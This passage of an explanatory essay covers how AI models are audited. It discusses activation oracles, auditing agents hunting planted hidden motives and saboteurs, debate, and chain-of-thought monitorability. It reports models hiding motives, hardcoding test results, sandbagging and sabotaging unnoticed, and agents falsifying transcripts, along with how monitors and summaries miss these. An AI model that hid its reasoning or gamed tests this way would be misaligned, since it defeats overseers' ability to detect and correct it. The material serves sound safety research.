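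Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But the predecessor, Llama-3-8B, is a separate model and did about as well as the copy, which suggests that the advantage comes from similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's. The larger Llama's results support this reading. It scored 33.8 after the researchers had trained a mapping from the small model's activations to its own, but only 12.6 with a mapping that started from random numbers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions a similar finding about judgements of language, where similarity between models largely explained the advantage of a model that reported on itself.

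This advantage may reflect only a shared format rather than introspection. A copy receives activations in the format that its own layers already use, whereas a different model first has to learn it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states and not just on clues in the input, and the model must also have a further representation that is about those states. The second condition matters because every output of a language model comes from its internal states. When a model classifies a review as positive, for example, it uses its representation of the review's tone, but that does not mean it is examining that representation.

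Singh and colleagues also re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In the first kind, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier with access only to the input did as well or better. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones unrelated to the text's meaning, a model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. In the second kind, models had to detect when researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. The models often reported an insertion when an unusual prompt had merely steered them towards the concept, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

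For people who want an accurate explanation, a trained copy that gives correct descriptions is useful whether or not it introspects. The argument matters more for people who hope to rely on the model they are talking to. Barez and colleagues think the main practical advantage of self-explanation is that anyone could ask the model a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, without special tools or access to its weights. But those users would see only the answer, so they could not tell whether it came from the model's internal states or was a good guess based on the conversation.

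### Blind spots in specialised oracles

If similarity helps, an oracle trained on activations from the very model under investigation should be the best at finding its secrets. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Then they trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the versions with secrets. The effect was clearest for versions that gave helpful hints and had trained only on Taboo:

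| Oracle's training activations came from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A version with a different secret word | 71% |
| A version with the same secret word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" version was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find other words. When a target model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

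A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, but the oracle did not name it in its answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the extra training in a group of middle layers, the oracle became more likely to name the word. The oracle probably learned to disregard the word because the word left a trace in all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question.

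The experiment covered five words in one small model, and the differences were smaller when the target refused to discuss its secret. If the explanation is right, natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness. Their score measures how far a reconstruction improves on the average list of activations. Anything present in every list is already part of that average, so mentioning it doesn't raise the score. The translations would therefore be more likely to miss a goal that a model always has than one it has only in certain situations. However, in one audit, an autoencoder that started from a model with a hidden motive did produce translations that mentioned the motive.

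An investigator can avoid the blind spot by using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, from before it acquired the secret, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This works if the secret came from later training and the earlier version still exists. If a model acquired a hidden goal during its original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

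## AI agents that investigate a whole model

An investigator with an oracle or a verbalizer still has to decide what to ask the target model, which tokens to translate, and how to interpret the results. Researchers have begun to give this work to auditing agents, which are language models that investigate a target over many steps, choose which tools to use, and report what they found.

### How an agent runs an audit

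Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an agent that could talk to its target and translate the target's activations into text. A successful audit went roughly like this:

1. The agent asks the target for ordinary things and notices something odd, such as chocolate in a recipe that doesn't need it.
2. It translates the target's activations across that answer.
3. Some of the translations describe the chocolate as an example of "known reward model biases". The agent forms the hypothesis that the target is trying to please the system that scored its answers in training.
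4. It tests the hypothesis with more questions and more translations.
5. It writes a report that names the motive, lists the odd behaviours and cites evidence.

The person who asked for the audit usually reads the report and perhaps a few excerpts. Most of the agent's conversations, tool output and abandoned hypotheses go unread, so the value of the audit depends on how often such reports are right. Researchers measure this on models in which they have planted a flaw, so they already know the right answer.

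### A hidden motive that people looked for first

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do so deliberately. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reason for doing so.

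*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what the motive was, and three of them found it. This shows that people can do such an audit, but four teams are too few to say how reliably. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't try again once they know the answer, and there are few other experts to recruit.

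Researchers can have an AI system repeat the same audit from scratch as many times as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the motive in 13% of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another layer of AI combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

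If attempts succeed independently 13% of the time, at least one of four will succeed

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. So unless "many" meant about four, either the agents tended to fail together or the combining step overlooked some correct findings. Recognising the right report among several wrong ones is a task in itself, and in a real audit nobody has the answer to compare them with. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same planted-flaw model that it used for the test, which may have raised the score.

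### Finding the motive without the training data

The 2025 agents relied heavily on searching the target's training data, where the documents about the Oxford study were waiting. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a test of whether an agent could manage without them. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the audit by Marks and colleagues, and gave it different sets of tools:

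| Tools besides conversation | How often the agent found the motive |
|---|---|
| No translations and no training data, even with other interpretability tools | Under 3% |
| Translations, no training data | 12–15% |
| Search of all the training data | More often with translations than without |
| Search of the first stage of training data only | More often than with all the data; translations added nothing |

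The figures in the top two rows come from Anthropic's summary of the work. Giving the agent a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agent had. The autoencoder had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models are biased.

Agents did worse with more data. When they had data from the later stages of training, they mostly searched there because they expected the fault to come from those stages. Agents that had only the earlier data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

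Being able to audit a model without its training data is useful because a real fault may have no document that describes it. The data responsible could be extremely rare, or the fault could arise from many harmless-looking examples together. Outside auditors may also have no access to a company's training data. The autoencoder that produced the translations was trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the target model and so already had some knowledge of the Oxford study. The test is still fair, because an auditor of a commercial model would probably also start with a copy of that model.

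The choice of layer is a bigger concern. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Translations from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to try several layers, and might have stopped at the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and the researchers checked its grading against 22 reports they had marked by hand. They had extended the rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which seems reasonable but favours agents with translations. The translations mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and did little to help them find more of the odd behaviours. Even with translations, at least 85% of audits without training data failed.

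### Fifty-six planted-flaw models

A tool that works on one hidden motive may not work on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted faults, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each fault in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. The models then tended to disclose their faults when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, with either a weaker or a stronger method.

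The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits. No group of human experts could do that many. Each audit ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right, which is more lenient than requiring the agent to name a single motive.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
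| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues passages that a helper AI began | 58.0% |
| Target writes messages as if it were the user, in settings a helper AI made up | 53.2% |
| Target finishes answers that a helper AI began | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Target's activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, those that learned the fault from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate slightly.

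These results are compatible with those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because the agents had different tasks in the two tests. In *AuditBench*, they had to identify a behaviour that the target displays when asked the right question. In the test with translations, they had to find the reason behind the target's behaviours, and the target had learned not to reveal that reason.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Having the target models continue passages exposed over 80% of the faults learned from documents, presumably because the models then wrote similar text. For models that had learned the fault from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

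Agents sometimes had good evidence but still wrote an incorrect report. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another target became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Agents also neglected useful tools. One tool required them to write the opening passages themselves, and they never used it in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

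### When the answer is already in print

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check an agent's explanation against what they planted. For mechanisms that nobody planted, they often compare the agent's explanation with one that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) examines how reliable these comparisons are.

The researchers took six circuits from earlier studies, including the one that completes the sentence about Ana and Luis. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received a list of the parts in each circuit and had to work out what each part does. In every round, it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. For instance, it replaced "gave" with "talked to" to test whether one attention head depended on verbs of giving. It made about 14 tool calls per part. Claude then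 grouped parts with similar roles, and GPT-5 compared the agent's descriptions with the experts' to judge which ones matched.

The agent agreed with the experts fairly often, but seldom completely. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about the scores.

Grading agents against experts' findings can penalize accurate answers, because the experts can be wrong or incomplete. One published study described an attention head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

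The agent may also remember the answer from the original study. When the researchers asked Claude about the two-name circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed particular heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, had seen the study too. The agent's work showed no sign of this recall, since it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original study's vocabulary.

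Even without memory, Claude can guess a method. For one task, it proposed a plausible method without seeing any data, and that method was close to the published one. The judge had only two to seven expert descriptions to choose from, depending on the task, so a random pick would be right half the time on tasks with two.

To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones. If Claude had relied on memory alone, its score should not have fallen. The score hardly changed until the mixture was more than 70% scrambled, then dropped sharply. So Claude did use the experiments, but its steady score before the drop could reflect memory or an ability to find the pattern despite the scrambled results.

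Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where two heads look, then separately the weights that determine what the heads copy, and define the distance between the heads as

d = ½(√JSD_look + √JSD_copy)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change, and is zero if they stay the same. A head's score is then

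s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. If the head were in the wrong group and the distances were the other way round, it would be −0.75. The average over all heads shows how well the groups hold together:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Claude without experiments, average |
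|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Two names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random groups on every task, but worse on average than the experts' groups. Its results varied a lot between runs, and its best run beat the experts on three of the five tasks. Researchers could therefore run an agent several times and keep the most coherent result.

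The measure tests only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would get full marks. An agent that remembered the experts' groups would also do well. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the problem of memorised answers.

### What people still have to read

An auditing agent can produce far more material than its users can read, so they depend on its summaries. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested how much these summaries lose. They trained three models to undermine Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations per audit, the number Anthropic would use before a release. It scored and summarised each one, then wrote an overall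 report. One researcher had two hours to decide which models were which. Spending all of that time on a single audit would have allowed about 3.4 seconds per conversation.

The researcher classified all five correctly, and was over 97% sure about each of the three saboteurs. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of them. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of notes. Averages also hide rare events. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.08. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the conversations the agent had scored highest.

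The harmless models in this test were unusually erratic, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have been enough to identify them if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that deliberately did slightly poor work might never produce a conversation that looks damning, in which case reading the worst ones would not catch it.

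Investigators had to read a real record of this kind in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Reading the messages and files alone would take 583 hours at 30 seconds each, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total.

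They therefore handed much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", using roughly $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI, whose agents they were investigating, raised its usage limits so they could get through the material quickly. They charted what the agents had discussed by sorting the messages into categories with an automatic classifier. The classifier was especially poor at telling two categories apart, so they merged those two. They warn that the counts may be imprecise.

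The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since METR estimates that about 7% contained small falsifications by the agents that produced them. The investigators also mistook a name that appeared throughout the messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work.

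## Whether an explanation written by an AI can be trusted

The investigators at OpenAI used AI agents that they called unreliable to find out what other AI agents had done. A sceptic could object that help of this kind gets people nowhere:

1. People want an explanation of a target model because they don't understand it well enough to trust it.
2. The explainer is also an AI that they don't understand well enough to trust.
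3. An explanation deserves no more trust than its source.
4. So people who receive the explanation are no better off than before.

Asking a third AI to explain the AI that wrote the explanation doesn't help, because the same objection applies to the third AI and to any AI asked to explain it. Philosophers call this kind of problem a regress.

The second premise is roughly true of the most capable explainers, but it treats trust as all or nothing. People can have good evidence that a language model labels neurons correctly nine times out of ten even if they don't know how it does so.

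The third premise is weaker. If a stranger tells you that 2,021 is 43 times 47, you can do the multiplication, and then the stranger's honesty no longer matters. Interpretability researchers can sometimes check an explanation in a similar way. For instance, translations of Claude's activations led researchers to search for the training examples that made it answer in Russian. Once they had found those examples, nobody had to trust the translations.

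A check on an AI's explanation needs checking too, unless it ends with something that people have better reason to trust than the AI, such as their own reading or a program whose steps a person specified. Many scores in interpretability research come from a language model that grades another model's work. These scores are only as reliable as the evidence that the grader is accurate, which may be a few dozen or a few hundred cases that researchers also graded by hand. People also have to carry out the check, and they may not bother if the explanation already convinces them.

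The third premise would also rule out much of what people learn from one another. Nobody can inspect a colleague's brain, and psychologists have found that people often make up plausible reasons for their own choices without realising it. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, argue that we cope with this by testing what people tell us. We ask what they would say if an assumption changed, and we notice when they contradict something they said earlier. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems in the same way.

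Checking for consistency is sensible, but it is a weak test because a model can give the same wrong account of itself every time. Chater and Myers accept that a capable system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter. We also assume that other people's minds work roughly like ours, which is much riskier to assume about a language model.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

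Leike's 2018 proposal assumed that judging work is usually easier than producing it. This is true of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and of circuits for a single input.

How hard an explanation is to check depends on what it claims. Suppose two AI agents each report on the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One reports that the year 2024 triggers the fault, which a person can confirm with a few prompts. The other reports that the model has no hidden faults, which no practical number of tests could confirm. A claim that something is absent is much harder to check than to make. People therefore gain most from explainers that provide evidence they can examine, such as a prompt that triggers the fault or the training document that caused it.

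Even a claim that comes with all its evidence can be hard to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge. A proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, yet OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be correct, but experts rejected one it had been confident about.

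### Proofs that people can verify but not understand

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on a human reader by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The part of Lean that does the checking is a fairly small program that people wrote and can examine. The check works the same way whether a professor or an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof, so the third premise of the regress fails.

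NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few mathematicians think OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, because its Lean version passed a computer check. But mathematicians have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, although he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

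In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante argues that people cannot put knowledge to use without understanding it, which would make experts who can work out what the AI did more valuable. He also asks whether a theorem has been proved at all if no human can understand the proof. This is a weaker point, since it seems odd to deny that the theorem is true if a reliable program has checked every step.

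On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

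Human readers have to check the results without a Lean proof, of which there are about 216 if each family has one main result. If an expert needed a working week for each, checking them all would take one person more than four years, although the model produced each in about three hours. Experts in the right subject are also scarce. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

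OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without Lean proofs.

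One weak point of a Lean proof is the translation from ordinary mathematical writing into code. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, claims that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's manuscript. He also argues that no general method can translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. People may still manage to translate a particular text, since his argument is only about general methods.

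Even if Hansen is right about the mismatch, the theorem may still have been proved. Lean checks a proof of whatever statement appears in the code, so to confirm the result, people only need to compare that statement, which is far shorter than the proof, with the original problem. But if Hansen is right, the manuscript doesn't faithfully explain the proof that Lean checked.

No program can check explanations of neural networks in the way that Lean checks proofs. Programs can prove some exact claims about small networks, such as that no slight change to a particular image will alter the network's answer. But the claims people most want to check are in ordinary words, such as "this feature represents deception" or "this model is trying to please its raters". Somebody would first have to turn these into exact statements about activations. The difficulty Hansen describes would then be worse, because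 people have not agreed on how to define deception in terms of activations.

### What each check can catch

Researchers therefore rely on a set of partial checks, each with its own gaps.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use the explanation to predict the target's behaviour on new inputs | Descriptions that are too broad, too narrow or empty | A wrong mechanism that gives the right predictions; inputs that nobody tries |
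| Change the part in question and run the target again | Parts that are active but have no effect | Backup parts; side effects of the change |
| Run the explainer on planted-flaw models | An explainer that seldom finds known faults | Natural faults that differ from the planted ones |
| Use a weaker but better understood explainer | Claims by a stronger explainer that the weaker one can refute | Anything too complex for the weaker one to recognise |
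| Compare several independent explainers | Chance errors and invented details | Errors that they all share |
| Have AI critics or debaters attack the explanation | Mistakes that a person can confirm once they have been pointed out | Mistakes that no critic finds; persuasive but wrong criticism |

Prediction and intervention deserve the most weight because they test an explanation against the target itself. Suppose an explainer claims that a hiring model ignores applicants' sex. An auditor can swap male and female first names on a thousand applications and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the model may still infer sex from other details, such as membership of a women's football club. The auditor can then look for a feature that represents the applicant's sex, alter its activation and see whether the scores change. If they still don't, that is good evidence for the claim, although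 the model could be using another feature that the auditor missed.

Testing an AI explainer on planted flaws shows how reliable it has been, but not whether a particular explanation is correct. Its record may be poor, as it was for the agents that searched for a hidden motive without training data. An explainer might also mislead people deliberately. Its record would then be a poor guide, because it could work honestly whenever it recognised a test.

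People have had longer to learn the typical mistakes of a weaker explainer, and it is less able to carry out an elaborate deception. However, it may not recognise what a stronger target is doing. This problem is sometimes small. For example, Llama-3-8B described the internals of its successor about as well as a copy of the successor did. But the two models were similar in size and ability, so the result is little evidence of how well an explainer would describe a far more capable target.

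People can also check a sample of the explanations. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random share, such as 5%, without knowing which explanations the automated checks have flagged. For 30 million features, 5% would be 1.5 million explanations, far too many for people to review. A random sample of 1,000, at ten minutes each, would take one person about a month and would give the overall error rate to within about three percentage points. But it would almost certainly miss a rare error that matters. If 30 of the 30 million explanations concealed something dangerous, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about one in a thousand.

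### Critics and debates

An AI critic can make a long explanation easier to check by showing people where to look. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This method suits bugs because a programmer can usually confirm one by running the code.

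In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and criticize each other's arguments in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge could reach the right answer to a question too hard to answer alone.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about short stories. Judges who had not read the story chose between two answers. Two language models that had the text each defended one answer over several rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

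Judges did not have to take the marked quotations on trust. In a debate about a neural network, a program could confirm that neuron 456 had an activation of 0.42, but a judge would still need the debaters to explain what that meant.

Later results were more mixed. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate worked better than a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with judges answering on their own, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, but it did not help consistently on other tasks. Explaining a model resembles the case with the hidden text in that the explainer has access to activations that the judge has not seen. However, a judge given the activations would still need an explanation of them,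 while a judge given the text could just read it.

Long arguments are also hard to judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the opponent is sure it contains a mistake but cannot find it. The judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague complaint. The mathematicians reading OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts are in a similar position, since a single wrong sign can ruin a proof.

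### How much a clean report is worth

Checks like these can show roughly how often an explainer finds a fault, and people can use that to decide how far a report should reassure them. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden fault. An auditing agent reports a fault in 80% of the models that have one, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't. The chance that a model has a fault despite a clean report is

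P(fault | clean) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

where p is the share of models with a fault, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault, and the agent gives 20 of those a clean report. It also gives a clean report to 855 of the 900 sound models. So 20 of the 875 models with clean reports have a fault, or 2.3%. The audit has cut the risk by more than three-quarters.

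Now suppose that the agent and the target learned from much the same data. The agent misses half of the faults it would otherwise have caught, because it has the same faults and treats them as normal. Its detection rate falls to 40%, so it gives clean reports to 60 of the 100 faulty models. The risk after a clean report is then 60 out of 915, or 6.6%, but a reader could not tell this from the report, which would look the same as before.

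A second audit helps only if it can fail in different ways from the first. If a second agent had the same 80% detection rate and made its mistakes independently, a second clean report would lower the risk from 2.3% to 0.5%. Adding any number of copies that always reached the same verdict as the first agent would leave the risk at 2.3%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any commercial model. Tests with planted flaws give a rough idea of the detection rate, which can be far below 80%. With a detection rate of 15%, about the best that agents achieved in finding the hidden motive without training data, a clean report would lower the risk only from 10% to 9%.

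Although 45 of the agent's 125 alarms in the original example are false, each alarm should come with evidence that people can follow up. In that respect, an alarm is more useful than a clean report, which gives people nothing specific to check.

Shared faults could also become more common over time. Barez and colleagues point out that an automated explainer can repeat one systematic error across every feature it describes, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another. They also warn of feedback loops. If developers use automated explanations to improve a model and then use that model to write the next explanations, an error can become more entrenched while scores keep rising. The usual remedy is to use explainers from different companies, but those are also trained on much of the same internet text.

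### Written reasoning

Most people who read an AI's account of itself see the working that a chatbot writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, and never see a neuron label or an audit report. Developers also use automatic monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. The chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model uses its own earlier words as input as it continues, and this gives it an advantage over an explanation written afterwards. But the model also does a great deal of computation that does not appear in the text.

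To test whether the reasoning a model gives is faithful, researchers often add a cue pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model changes its answer to B, the cue probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the professor. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. They also found some evidence that training with reward models makes a model's account less faithful.

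Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, and both Claude and DeepSeek-R1 left the hint out of their reasoning more than half the time. R1 mentioned the hint less often than in the test by Chua and Evans, which suggests that no single rate describes a model. The rate can also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A test with only harmful hints would have made its reasoning look almost completely faithful.

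Models can also give misleading reasons when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of those arguments probably didn't produce the answer. The paper reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others on its tests, but not entirely faithful.

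Researchers can intervene on written reasoning more easily than on activations because they can edit the text. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and let the model answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, it did not need that half. The paper also cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who object that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside.

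A monitor needs a model's reasoning to reveal any misbehaviour, even if the account isn't completely faithful. Researchers call this property monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had become worse in GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

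Those results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it believes that Astra is better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

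Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. People would then depend more on explainers that translate activations, but about three-quarters of the specific claims in Anthropic's translations were false.

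## How AI explanations affect the people who read them

Someone who reads a translation of Claude's activations may feel that they now understand the model, even if the translation is wrong. That feeling is poor evidence of understanding. A better test is whether the reader can do something they could not do before, such as predict the model's next answer or fix a fault.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

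Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

where the predictions are about what the model will do on new inputs. Suppose 50 people each predict the bank's decisions on ten new applicants, and half of them have read an explanation of how the bank decides. If the readers get 200 of their 250 predictions right and the others get 150, the utility is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A similar measure for debugging counts the errors that people manage to fix.

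A utility of zero doesn't always mean that the explanation had no effect. Suppose it describes the bank's rules correctly for 80 applicants in every 100 and wrongly for the other 20:

| | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 applicants it fits | 64 | 72 |
| 20 applicants it doesn't fit | 10 | 2 |
| All 100 | 74 | 74 |

The readers do no better overall, and they are now wrong about nearly every applicant the explanation gets wrong. An auditor would most want them to notice those cases.

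The result also depends on who reads the explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in another field, or the reverse. They add that studies with human readers are expensive. OpenAI's scores for neuron descriptions measure how well GPT-4, rather than a person, can predict a neuron's activity from its description, and a person may do better or worse.

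### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of things much simpler than language models. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again (described in Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*).

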